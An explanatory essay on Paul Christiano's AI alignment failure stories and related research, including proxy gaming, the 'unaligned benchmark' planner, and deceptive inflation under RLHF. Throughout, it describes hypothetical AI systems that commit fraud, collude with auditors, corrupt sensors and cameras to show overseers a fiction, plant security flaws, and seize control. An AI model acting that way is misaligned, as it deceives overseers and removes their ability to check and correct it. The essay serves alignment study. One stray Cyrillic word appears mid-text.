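# The 2021 stories of AI failure in a world that looks fine

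## The 2019 essay and the questions it left open

In April 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with building machines whose aims fit those of the people who use them, published a short imagined history called "Another (outer) alignment failure story". In it, companies and governments train machines to produce results that look good. The machines succeed, and people lose control of the world while the evidence that reaches them stays favorable. A few shorter stories of the same kind appeared around it in 2021. In these stories, AI spreads through the economy, does useful work for years, and sometimes fails in ways that people then repair. This differs from the familiar picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a system escapes from a laboratory and takes the world by surprise.

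The stories fill in the outline in Christiano's March 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. The essay is brief and uses some terms without explaining them.

### Training signals and four terms

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs. They let it act, score what it did, and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the numbers slightly toward values that would have scored higher. After enough rounds the network is good at getting high scores, which may or may not mean it is good at the job.

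Christiano explained the difference to Filan (2021), who interviews alignment researchers for the podcast AXRP, using the example of a warehouse whose logistics are run by an AI in a distant data center. Records of how the deliveries went reach the data center over days or weeks, and perhaps months later someone marks a week as a good one and adds it to the data for the next round of training. The company wants goods to arrive on time, but the training uses a record of when they arrived. That record is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in during training for what people want. The AI could improve the record by running the logistics better or by tampering with the record.

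The company cares about some value U but can compute only a measurement M, so training searches for behavior with a high M. As long as honest work is the easiest way to raise M, the search also finds behavior with a high U. The trouble starts when it finds behavior with a high M but a low U.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, published in April 2018, Christiano had defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this intent alignment. Because the definition concerns motive and not competence, an assistant who mistakenly buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned. An assistant who cares only about getting a good performance review is not aligned, even if the work is excellent. Christiano told Filan that he expects a fairly long period in which AI systems resemble this second assistant but still add a great deal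 of value.

"Trying" is shorthand here. Christiano grants that a network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to beliefs and desires, so he instead uses a definition from the designer's point of view. By this definition, a system is optimizing for disaster if its designer cannot say which outputs would lead to disaster but has reason to think that whatever the system outputs is especially likely to be one of them.

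Intent alignment can fail in two ways. In an outer alignment failure, the training objective rewards the wrong thing and the system pursues that objective. For example, a warehouse AI rewarded for recorded delivery times might falsify the records. In an inner alignment failure, the system ends up with a goal different from its training objective. A warehouse AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, might deliver on time only because good scores lead the engineers to build more networks like it. Christiano described the paperclip case to Filan as "radically more speculative". He also doubts that the two labels sort problems cleanly. He uses them mostly for a two-step plan in which researchers first find an objective that captures what people want well enough, then build a system that adopts it.

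The last term is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, much faster than today, when world output doubles roughly every twenty years. Christiano told Filan his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete, which would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

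### Getting what you measure

Christiano opens the 2019 essay by saying that he expects AI failure to look more ordinary than the stock image of a malicious AI that quickly overpowers its makers. He describes this failure in two parts.

Part one starts from the idea that trial and error needs an outcome that is quick and easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever persuades him. But these methods don't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists pairs of goals that differ in this way, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's effective control over resources.

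The gap in these pairs existed before AI. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and to help decide officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40 percent. Clarke took the figures from a podcast, so they only illustrate the pattern. Crime did fall, but the reported rate fell further because officers whose careers depended on it could also lower it by not recording crimes.

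Christiano argued that machine learning would widen the gap because it can try far more strategies than any police department. In his scenario, profit is for a time a fair measure of what a company does for its customers, but under enough pressure to increase it, companies turn to manipulating customers, capturing regulators and outright theft. Police forces reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors hold shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers falsely persuade them that their money is affecting the world.

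People can correct this for a while by noticing abuses, improving the measures and forbidding certain tactics. As things grow more complicated, the correcting becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so it also passes to machines that learn by trial and error and therefore need a measurable goal of their own. Eventually, any large attempt at reform meets resistance from millions of systems optimizing for something the reform would lower.

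Christiano added that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it, and populist movements might push for reform without knowing what to aim for. A country that seriously slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree for respectable reasons, since people would be getting richer for a while and one could fairly ask whether the machines' goals were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The machines would also be optimizing for the appearance of prosperity.

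The claim is plausible, but if the statistics look much the same in a world that is going well and in one that is slipping out of human control, then neither good statistics nor a contented public is evidence against Christiano's account. Anyone who holds the view needs to say what else would show it to be false, and part one does not include this. It ends with what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", in which people spread through the stars with their values reduced to one force among many.

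### Systems that seek influence

Part two begins by describing how training tries out enormous numbers of policies (ways of acting) and keeps the ones that score well. Once some of these policies understand the world in detail, a policy that seeks influence for its own ends will score well too, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence.

Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such a policy. One reason for worry is that a great many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its makers intended is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies a little at a time, so a system might settle into roughly the right behavior before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible but less likely that they would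 appear almost every time, even against a concerted effort to prevent it.

Systems that seek responsibility would be hard to remove once present. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, the best strategy for such a system is to seem that way. Whoever polices these systems has to understand more than the systems do. When machines outthink people, the policing must be automated too, and the systems that do it come out of the same kind of training.

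Part two describes a fairly definite course of events. At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated company runs off with money or a law enforcement system seizes resources and resists being shut down. People deal with these cases, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized accident that makes the danger clear while there is still time to correct it. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail, which puts others into situations unlike those they trained on, and the failures spread. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". He also allowed for a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect.

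Part one is roughly an outer alignment failure and part two roughly an inner alignment failure, but Christiano saw no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

### What was missing

Part one of the essay does not specify a training signal. A mayor can tell a police department to "reduce reported crime", but a training run needs something more definite, such as a person's rating of last month's work. Much then depends on who gives the rating, what that person can see, and whether a fraud discovered a year later still counts against the system that committed it.

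The 2019 essay also leaves out who does the repairing, referring only to a "we" that recognizes problems and imposes restrictions. Christiano did not specify whether "we" are engineers, regulators or customers, or what they can do when a fix hurts their own firm. He also gave no timeline, though he wrote that he would be scared "even if we have several years".

The largest gap is that part one has no clear ending. Part two has two, but both depend on systems with hidden aims of their own. A reader therefore cannot tell whether, without any influence-seekers, machines that faithfully pursue the measurements people gave them could leave people permanently unable to take back control.

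Clarke's experience is good evidence that attentive readers got stuck at this point. Clarke spent about seventy hours on the essay, talked to about ten people, and chose part one because it was "more confusing and nebulous than part 2". Clarke reasoned that since machines do not directly cause human extinction in part one, it describes an existential catastrophe only if the bad state of affairs gets locked in, and Christiano had not made clear why it would.

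Clarke supplied five mechanisms. Companies and governments that decline to use AI systems lose ground to those that do, so restraint requires collective action. Powerful people who profit from the systems will lobby against restrictions. Real ambiguity about whether things are going badly will delay a response, especially since those who think all is well will have statistics to support them. People will come to depend on AI systems and lose the skills needed to replace them, for example if a country closes its medical schools because its doctors are now AIs. Finally, the systems may oppose attempts to take influence back, since switching them off would lower whatever they are optimizing.

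Clarke looked for precedents in climate change, the spread of agriculture and, most closely, the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained by trading land for guns, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Early contact was mostly peaceful and profitable, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British had established themselves, they turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war. The settlers wanted land for themselves and were prepared to fight for it. The analogy is instructive, but it assumes the machines would be similar, and part one leaves unclear whether a machine that minimizes complaints would fight for anything. Clarke saw this difficulty and made the answer depend on how general the machines are. A police AI with a narrow task and a deadline at the end of the day might merely offer better protection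 to people who do not complain, while a more general one might divide its opponents or cut the funding for research into its replacement.

Readers disagreed widely in the replies to Clarke's post. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought that dependency and opposition were the main mechanisms and that the other three mattered less. Shah also asked whether the AIs in part one replace individual workers or whole institutions. Clarke had been picturing institutions, but agreed that workers fitted the essay better and admitted being "pretty confused" about what that would look like.

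Readers also disagreed about how bad the outcome was, though the evidence is only one post and a handful of replies. Clarke laid out four readings. In one, humans slowly die out as insects do today. In another, they spend their lives in addictive and unrewarding virtual worlds. The other two futures are better than the present, but humanity forgoes most of what it could have had. Clarke thought Christiano had one of these better futures in mind, where human values keep some influence and people can use perhaps 1 percent of the resources of the cosmos. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, held that if a machine pursues almost any easily measured goal hard enough, no humans will be left.

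### Why people answered with stories

Further general arguments would have had trouble closing these gaps. The claim that proxies diverge from what we care about can be true even if no one can say what happens when they do. A story has to include specifics, such as who chooses a measurement, whether anyone notices a problem, and what someone then does about it, and a critic can object to any of them.

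By March 2021 Christiano had made this into a way of doing research. He would think of a method for training an AI safely, then look for a plausible story in which the method produces a machine that deceives its makers and resists correction. If he found one, he rejected or changed the method. A story counted as plausible if nothing in it contradicted what he knew about the world, and he added detail to see whether it stayed consistent.

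Some stories were incoherent. One described an AI that predicts events by simulating the world down to its atoms, but the computer running the simulation is part of the world it would have to simulate. Christiano rewrote the story with a coarser simulation, and the original worry still applied. This is roughly how the method is meant to work. Writing out the details exposes a mistake, and the writer can then see whether it mattered.

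The method tests whether a failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how probable it is. Christiano wrote that one of his own examples, in which a machine shows its overseers a convincing fiction through their cameras, was pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and might take a long time. Every added detail also makes a story less likely to come true as told, and he had acknowledged in the 2019 essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. So the fair way to challenge such a story is to find a step that could not happen, or that people would easily prevent, and check whether the story still works without it.

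In *Vignettes workshop*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to spend 25 and 26 June 2021 online writing short future histories, or "vignettes", and criticizing one another's. Participants needed no literary skill and could come just to criticize. His sample objections included "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and a request to explain why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Kokotajlo organized the workshop with Katja Grace, following a smaller trial day some months earlier.

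By October the exercise had its own page, AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). The page describes the процедure as writing a draft, asking for comments on its realism, and revising it, then repeating these steps until the objections subside. The first purpose it lists is to check that abstract views about the future have plausible concrete versions, and this applies to hopeful scenarios as well as those that end in extinction.

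AI Impacts had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so the number of vignettes that end badly doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is. Objections in such a loop can also subside either because the story is sound or because its readers share the author's assumptions. The participants came largely from one small community, reached through its own websites, and an outsider might well have objected to a different part of the story.

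## The April 2021 story, stage by stage

Christiano wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* a few months before he posted it, and a similar story by the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him to publish. He called it the latest in a long series of gradually improving attempts and expected to keep changing it. It is a few pages long and has no named characters. The narrator is a "we" that sometimes means one investor or factory owner and sometimes the American public. In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, cited the story as one way that AI systems' habit of making poor work look successful could eventually lead to a takeover.

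Christiano began by saying how the story differs from what he expected. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder than he thought likely, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse, mainly because he expected people to have more time to work on the problem and to make more progress. Inner alignment is also a surprisingly small problem, so the machines pursue what their training rewards.

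He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes, meaning he thought there was roughly a 10 to 20 percent chance that reality would be at least as extreme on any given axis. Multiplying the three chances gives less than 1 percent, but that figure means little because the axes depend on one another. A bad outcome is more likely if alignment is hard and less likely if society is competent.

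### A boom that people understand

At the start, machine learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Others help write software or design new factories and their robots. Automated finance systems choose investments using complicated forecasts and audits, which are also automated. Power plants, roads and fleets of trucks appear quickly. Investors are terrified of missing out. Nobody knows whether this is a bubble, but huge solar farms are visibly going up.

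The boom is also self-reinforcing. AI systems design new AI systems, test variations and order enormous computing clusters. Robots build the clusters, and automated investors fund them. New chip plants open faster than ever.

Defense contractors also use machine learning to design drones, and the Department of Defense uses it to help decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects machines to control the drones in a real war, because the fighting would be too fast and complicated for people to follow. American defense officials are frightened because they have no idea what such a war would look like. Their top priority is still to keep the American boom going as fast as China's, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

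At this stage things still more or less make sense to people. They can judge whether a proposed factory is a good one, and nothing in the story would prevent them from canceling it. They have little wish to, because they are making a lot of money and feel they are living at the most exciting time in history.

### From judging designs to judging results

The pace picks up, and people lose the ability to evaluate what the machines propose. A company can no longer train a system to produce factory designs that look good to its engineers, because the engineers don't know exactly what the robots in the factory are doing or why. They can't weigh quality against robustness and cost, or say why one robot is better than another.

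Investors have the same trouble. The case for an investment now depends on claims about where the whole economy will be in six months, and many of these claims seem alien. No human investor can assess even the recognizable ones, such as a forecast of electricity prices. Military planners can't picture a battle in which each side tries to shoot down billions of drones and disrupt the other's communications, or a long war in which the two sides might attack each other's industry.

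So people start to judge by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders, that American cities stay safe in elaborate war games, and that consumers like the factories' products. They can see their investment balances rising. The machines start to learn from these results too.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about a very similar world, Christiano (2023) compared this to a breeder selecting an organism by how well it does, ignoring how it makes its decisions. He pointed out that most people already rely on systems they can't explain. He could not explain what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse himself, and he trusts that someone has arranged it sensibly. In the world he described, hardly anyone is left who could explain how such systems work.

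People have therefore given up checking reasons, but they can still check results. For example, an investor who doubts an account balance can try to withdraw the money.

### Three stumbles

When the narrator tries to use the money, it isn't there. An AI financial advisor had put it into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Regulators eventually shut the fund down, but people with bad AI advisors still lose a lot.

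Next, the narrator's factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, producing an excellent fourth-quarter report that doesn't correspond to any revenue.

The last stumble comes in a war game where drones are supposed to defend a city, and their commanders judge them by the reports that come out of it. The drones let the enemy take the city on the condition that they can corrupt those reports to make everything there look great.

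When a reader asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano began with the advisor and the factory. Those systems understand that their customers will be unhappy to discover the fraud several months later, but go ahead anyway. He meant these cases as examples of a broader class of warning shots, accidents that reveal a danger while people can still correct it. None does much lasting damage. In each, someone eventually discovers a fact the machine had hidden, in time for people to act on it, as the regulators do when they close the fund.

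### The repairs, and a world that outgrows them

Christiano's narrator says these problems are not hard to fix. People stop training financial advisors on the account balance alone. If an investment later turns out to be fraudulent, the advisor that chose it receives a large penalty. The machines have seen enough examples of fraud to understand the idea, so they avoid anything that people will eventually recognize as fraudulent.

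The other two repairs are similar. When someone corrects an audit, training uses the corrected figures in place of the old ones and adds a large penalty. Commanders stop relying on communications from inside a city and add satellites and other indicators. The machines learn to treat an early number, such as this quarter's profit, as a hint about the final verdict, which includes whether anything looks suspicious next year.

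People then audit the auditors and train systems to predict the readings of a vast number of sensors, so that anything slightly odd will stand out. If someone threatens an auditor, the cameras in the auditor's office or the recorded email traffic will show it. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others cover the same spot.

Meanwhile, the economy becomes much stranger. Automated factories now mostly make components for other automated factories. Automated research produces machines that few people understand, using calculations that people can verify only by experiment. Academics contribute little of their own and now study AI's designs and what they suggest about the future of industry. Industrial centers grow in places where hardly anyone used to live, and most of their output goes into further construction, several steps away from anything a person will use.

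Chief executives mainly decide how to delegate to machines. They can still sound as if they understand their companies, but only because AI assistants supply the talking points. Some regulations never change and people work around them, some regulatory agencies are thoroughly corrupt, and others adopt whatever policies AI-assisted lobbyists are pushing. Automated procurement systems buy weapons from fully automated contractors, and the people in charge of the resulting army can't understand it.

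Many people find this very frightening. Christiano compares it to a train that is already going too fast to jump off and gets noticeably faster every month. The narrator is still confident at this point that people could stop it. They understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what is happening. A country that did this alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. A joint halt with China would avoid that problem, and Christiano told a reader that he did not think a negotiated halt was infeasible.

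People also have good reasons to keep relying on AI. Builders are putting up huge numbers of beautiful homes, the products are excellent, and for the first time in a while society seems to be getting better for everyone. By 2020, most people had already stopped expecting to understand the world. As long as things are going well, it isn't clear to them what the harm would be.

Some people remain uneasy because they remember that a carelessly trained system will immediately betray its owner for a good training reward. Nobody deploys systems like that any more. But the defense establishment and AI safety researchers know that none of this has been tested in a real war, which would unfold extremely quickly. No war occurs in the story. Christiano told a reader that its absence mostly followed the recent trend, and that a war might come before the boom.

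### The drones that no one answers for

Most people stay well away from the automated economy, but drones are everywhere the law allows them. Eventually drones become able to do serious harm that is very hard to trace to any person or company a court could hold responsible. Every city then needs automated defenses. In a city without them, or with sloppy ones, drones come down to steal, kidnap and extort.

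Christiano adds in parentheses that it never gets quite that terrifying. People see the danger approaching and try very hard to fix it first.

They succeed. New regulations make attacks easier to attribute, though nobody really understands how the regulations or the accompanying surveillance work. People do know that there are many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, that someone will be held responsible if a drone flies into their city and causes damage, and that they end up pretty safe.

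The solution works through training. Harm done by a drone now counts against the system responsible, and the mechanism for assigning blame covers every AI in the world. An AI that hurts people can expect to be held accountable, so it avoids actions that would predictably get it blamed. Other AIs built and maintain this mechanism.

The arrangement lasts, and constant upgrades make it harder to understand. It comes to depend on complex dealings among autonomous corporations, automated regulators and automated police, and on complete inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone. American competitiveness hardly suffers, because people can tell when a proposed rule would reduce it and strongly prefer an alternative that gives them what they want without doing so.

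States also sign treaties against the worst offenses. People can't tell what the treaties really do, but they can tell that the treaties work to some extent, because no one is dying. One reader of the story asked how people could tell even that, since they rely so heavily on news reports for such things. At this stage, Christiano's narrator takes the reports to be true.

Scholars study the treaties and occasionally suggest a slight improvement, much as biologists today study a living system they have little hope of fully understanding. In the 2023 talk, Christiano used the same comparison for the running of a data center. When something damages it, it somehow recovers, and he has a sense of what it is for but doesn't know how it recovers.

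People can still see whether they are safe, and they can reject a rule if they can foresee its drawbacks, but they can no longer inspect the system that protects them. Switching it off would bring back the drone problem.

### Comfort and resignation

The world keeps changing faster. People are better educated and better trained than before, and healthier and happier in every way they can measure. They have extremely capable AI tutors to explain what is going on. But people learn far more slowly than the automated world changes, and the gap keeps growing.

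When a reader asked why AI-made propaganda hadn't driven everyone mad, Christiano answered that by the time AI is good enough to cause that kind of trouble, most people never see hostile messages. They ignore strangers, and automated systems usually read a message first and tell the recipient what effect it is meant to have. The sender has often put down a deposit or accepted legal liability for any harm. The people who are easiest to manipulate stop shaping the future for a while, although he expected many to return later, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. He thought the real problem might prove too hard for civilization to handle, though it did not seem especially hard in principle.

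In the story, most people are happy and resigned to wherever events take them. They are happy partly because they would have taken a different course if the forecasts had shown that this one would make people unhappy. They used to work on better ways of monitoring for problems, but that work has also become too sophisticated for them, and they no longer control it.

A few people still complain, and the narrator concedes that they have a point. People had built an immense system to make sure that no one ever reports trouble. While building it, they understood the outside world well enough to be fairly sure that anything terrible would cause a report. That is no longer true. Machines built and installed the sensors and built the networks that carry the data. Any potential attacker is now invisible, widely dispersed and extremely sophisticated.

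The systems that are supposed to prevent someone from raising a private army are run by AIs whose only real goal is that no problem ever gets reported. To find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, people have to ask another AI, whose answers have been shaped by training toward the same goal. People can measure their own health and wealth as well as ever, but they have no independent way to check whether the monitoring still works.

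### Alarms that carry no information

For a while there are watchdogs, AI systems whose training rewards them for finding and explaining dangers. At first they can show people why a particular development is part of a growing danger, and people respond with changes that prevent real trouble.

Later, people can't tell the real warnings from the bogus ones. A system trained to find frightening stories could always produce some false ones, and the share of meaningful warnings gradually falls to zero. The watchdogs can still scare people on request, but everyone has long since become numb.

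Investigating a warning doesn't help. Ordinary AI auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be more skeptical always find one but can never demonstrate it in a way that a person could understand. Sometimes people take the factory apart themselves and find huge quantities of robots and components they don't understand. They can follow one piece of machinery along the supply chain from factory to factory without ever learning what it is for.

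People therefore still have physical access, at least to this factory. They can also still prevent machines from grabbing power and using it to cause damage that a camera would record, because the forecasts would show it in advance. Christiano's narrator says people and their machines have done this work so well that there is basically no chance of such a catastrophe.

### A breakdown that no report records

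In the end, the systems for detecting problems fail completely, and no report shows it. Some sensors acquire security flaws, and communications systems break down. Machines physically destroy other sensors, moving too quickly for anyone to detect them easily. They seize the data centers and permanently replace the training data with images of perfect news. They also stop or kill the people who would try to intervene.

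Christiano told a reader that the machines that build and defend the sensor networks deliberately put flaws in the sensors, for use by attackers who will help make it look as if nothing is wrong. The drones in the early war game had made the same deal over a single city.

Another reader asked whether the AIs had all joined one side. Christiano did not think so. He imagined them constantly competing, mostly in very ordinary ways, such as the marketing AIs of McDonald's and Burger King going after the same customers. But many of them would prefer an outcome in which people are deluded, so they would tend to bring it about. He had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly.

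Experts who had thought about the problem are not especially surprised. There was no sudden event they could have avoided by knowing about it, and they had no way to build better sensors fast enough. By now people can no longer check or stop anything, though everything is perfect from the machines' perspective.

### What happens to the people

The story describes people only as "either dead or totally disempowered", and one reader asked which. The machines might kill only those who fought back, and leave everyone else to go on buying goods and giving feedback on them. Or, once people had lost control, the machines might have no reason to keep them alive.

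Christiano thought the machines would most likely either kill people incidentally while seizing the sensors, since that would probably be the easiest way to deal with them, or set aside a negligible fraction of their resources to keep people alive and happy but without any power.

He offered several reasons why machines might do the second. They might give some weight to more than one moral view, or simply be nice. Or they might engage in acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate. An AI would suspect that it was living in a simulation run by humans who had solved alignment in their own world. Those humans might give up a small part of their resources in exchange for decent treatment of the people in the story, and the AI would keep people alive to earn those resources.

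In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover of any kind and an 11 percent chance that most humans would die because of one. These figures imply about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill most people. He warned that they were best guesses that changed from day to day. He allowed for survival mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little.

### The version Christiano thought likelier

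At the end of April 2021, in *AMA*, a two-day online question session, someone asked Christiano to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and explain why. He answered that his best guess was "kind of like this story", with some changes. In his version, people would not even be using the best available methods, and the machines' long-term forecasts would be poor and would not reflect the real chance that the whole system might collapse.

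As a result, there would be no elaborate seizure of the sensors. Things would go visibly wrong and everyone would be yelling about it, but the drift would continue anyway. The biggest difference might be in the watchdogs, which could argue fairly well that things were going wrong. In the April 2021 story, people fix every problem that a watchdog can explain to them, so only the incomprehensible ones remain. Christiano expected that in reality people would fix the obvious problems but leave others that were still fairly obvious, though not quite obvious enough for institutions to respond intelligently.

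In his notes to the story, he had already expressed similar doubts that society would be this competent or unified. He could imagine many stories in which things go wrong much earlier, with AI committing widespread fraud and theft until the means of correcting it break down and civilization collapses.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano presented a world much like that of the April 2021 story as the setting for the single most likely route to catastrophe. In that world, AI systems run the factories, make most of the trades and would fight any war, and people rely mostly on other AI systems to detect and correct their bad behavior. He added that even his optimistic futures reach a point where AI systems could take over if they all acted together, but in those futures people delay that point until they have good reason to be confident that the systems would not try.

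## What the machines are trained to do

Every machine in the April 2021 story has the same kind of objective, whether it manages investments, audits a factory or defends a city. It chooses the plan whose outcome people will judge to be good in hindsight, with instruments and other AI systems to help them.

The judges are people, though a model that imitates their ratings may replace them. The judges have many instruments and penalize fraud they discover later, so a machine gains little by fooling one tired person.

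The training objective leaves out anything operators never discover. They would object to many plans if someone explained them fully, but training counts only the objections they actually make. These two sets of objections mostly coincide as long as people understand what is going on around them.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano also assumes that the machines all generalize "correctly" from this training, meaning that in new situations they still try to make things look good to this augmented human judgment. The quotation marks are his, since the behavior is correct only by the standard of the training. He thought there was a pretty good chance that real systems would learn some other goal.

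### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano modeled the machines loosely on an algorithm he had described in March 2018 and called the "unaligned benchmark". He presented it as a concrete example of a powerful and possibly dangerous AI rather than as a recommendation. He wanted to work out how it might cause trouble and then look for a safer variant that performs nearly as well. The further a safe method falls short of the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safety and accept the risk.

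The AI in this algorithm takes input from cameras and acts on the world through motors. Engineers train several of its parts at the same time.

One part is a predictive model, trained on records of the AI's actions and the camera footage that followed. Given a proposed series of actions, it generates the footage that would probably result.

People look at a series of actions together with the predicted footage and rate it. A second model learns to predict their ratings, so the system can score many possible futures without asking anyone. The engineers show people the futures the system currently scores highest, so people review the plans it is most likely to carry out.

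The rest is a search, borrowed from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess and Go. One network suggests promising actions and another estimates how well a situation will turn out. The search uses both to explore many sequences of actions, and its results help train the two networks, so the next search starts from better guesses. The search looks for actions that lead to footage people would rate highly, just as in chess it looks for moves that lead to a win.

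Christiano thought that with very powerful networks, such a system could plausibly outcompete people by a wide margin. But as it improves, people can no longer tell why it takes many of its actions. They can still see the list of actions, but they can only judge whether the footage looks good.

Christiano considered two things that raters might score, whether people remain in control and how good the outcome is, and thought neither would work. Raters can tell only whether people appear to be in control. Real control helps a machine produce appealing footage further into the future, so the search will favor plans in which the machine takes real control and people only appear to have it. Raters could look ahead to a moment when people try to use their control and check whether they get what they want, but they would then be judging how good the outcome is. That would require evaluating an entire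 world, far in the future and under unfamiliar conditions, from what appears on a screen.

The rating model can also give a very high score to footage unlike anything in its training data, even though a person would reject it at once. Engineers can often correct this by having people rate the footage and training the model on their ratings, but retraining doesn't help with footage that people would also rate highly.

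The language models that companies now use as agents do not plan by searching through predicted video. Christiano allowed that AI could easily work in a totally different way from the benchmark, but he thought the basic story would survive many such changes, including large differences in how much the systems rely on explicit planning. He seems right about the direction in which training pushes, since gradient descent also searches for whatever scores well, though among ways of acting instead of among plans. It is less clear that the trained model would pursue high ratings as single-mindedly as an explicit search does.

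### A fiction on the cameras

In March 2021, a month before he posted the story, Christiano described in four steps how the benchmark could go badly wrong.

1. The predictive model understands the world better than the people who rate its predictions.
2. Some plans gain influence in ways that are obvious to the model but that people cannot see or understand.
3. The machine could use this influence to hack the cameras and create a fiction that convinces anyone who watches the predicted video.
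4. The fiction can look much better than any future that could really happen, so the search settles on a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to create the fiction.

He suggested that the machine might choose configuration settings that open a security hole nobody recognizes, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or, while designing a new computing cluster, it might corrupt the tests that measure the cluster's performance.

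The search would end up at a fiction just by doing what its designers built it to do, with no hidden aim at any step. Christiano's 2018 description attributes this to the world putting many more constraints on what can happen than on what reaches a sensor. Controlling the video is enough to make a city look safe, without the policing, repairs and luck needed to make it safe. Raters give low ratings to plans they can see through, so the search drops those plans and keeps the fakes that people can't detect.

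This argument fails for a weak machine, because faking the view from every camera in a city, consistently and for years, is much harder than doing a decent job. Step four therefore depends on a machine so capable that faking the views has become an easier way to get a high rating than doing the job.

Christiano also looked for a way training could fail even if the raters had AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed. In his scenario, the predictive model learns so much physics from video that it can also predict events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. The assistants can't access these off-camera predictions, because training found the model through a search too large for them to repeat or divide among themselves. People can either refuse to use the model and lose to competitors who do use it, or trust it and risk choosing a plan whose crucial part happens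 off camera.

This is the kind of worst case Christiano was looking for, and it gives no reason to think that assistants usually fail. Still, he told a reader that the AIs in the April 2021 story had gone through this kind of training, or something better that people had thought of by then.

### Eight against ten

Let s be the state of the world after a machine has carried out its plan, and let o be everything that people observe about that state. People care about V(s), the value of that state, but training rewards R(o), the rating people give to what they observe. In the warehouse problem, late deliveries are part of s and the delivery record is part of o.

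In an invented example, a machine that protects a city can choose between two plans. Under the honest plan, it does good work, but a few burglaries still happen and people hear about them. Under the staged plan, it lets looters take the city and feeds the cameras fake images of peaceful streets.

| Plan | Value of the world, V(s) | Rating of what people see, R(o) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 |
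| Staged | -50 | 10 |

A search that maximizes R(o) picks the staged plan, because 10 is more than 8. The -50 does not affect the choice, so the machine would choose the same plan if looters did a hundred times as much damage, as long as the pictures stayed the same. Even if the machine could make the streets truly spotless, that plan would also score 10, so the machine would have no reason to prefer it.

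The example depends on the raters believing the pictures. If they suspect that a share p of spotless footage is staged, they should rate it at 10(1 - p) - 50p, or 10 - 60p, which is below 8 once p exceeds 1/30. Mild suspicion is therefore enough to give the honest plan the higher rating here. But it also lowers the rating of a city that really is spotless, so a machine that could provide one would be rated higher if it left a few burglars in the city.

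### Deceptive inflation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out a general version of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better output from each pair they are shown. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the AI toward outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The model of the human judge is fairly generous. The person sees o, forms a belief about which states could have produced it, and works out the average value of those states, R(o). When the person compares two outputs, the chance of choosing one rises smoothly with how far its R exceeds the other's. Given unlimited comparisons, a learner can infer the differences in R from these chances, and so recover R up to a constant. If the same state always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF trains the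 AI to maximize R.

Lang and colleagues define two errors to measure how far this misleads people. The overestimation error is the amount by which R(o) exceeds V(s), and the underestimation error is the amount by which V(s) exceeds R(o). Either error is zero when there is no such excess. In the example above, the staged plan has an overestimation error of 60 and the honest plan has none.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if its average overestimation error is larger, meaning that people overrate its work by more, and its average score, R, is also higher. The staged plan meets both conditions compared with the honest plan. The definition does not mention what the machine intends or believes.

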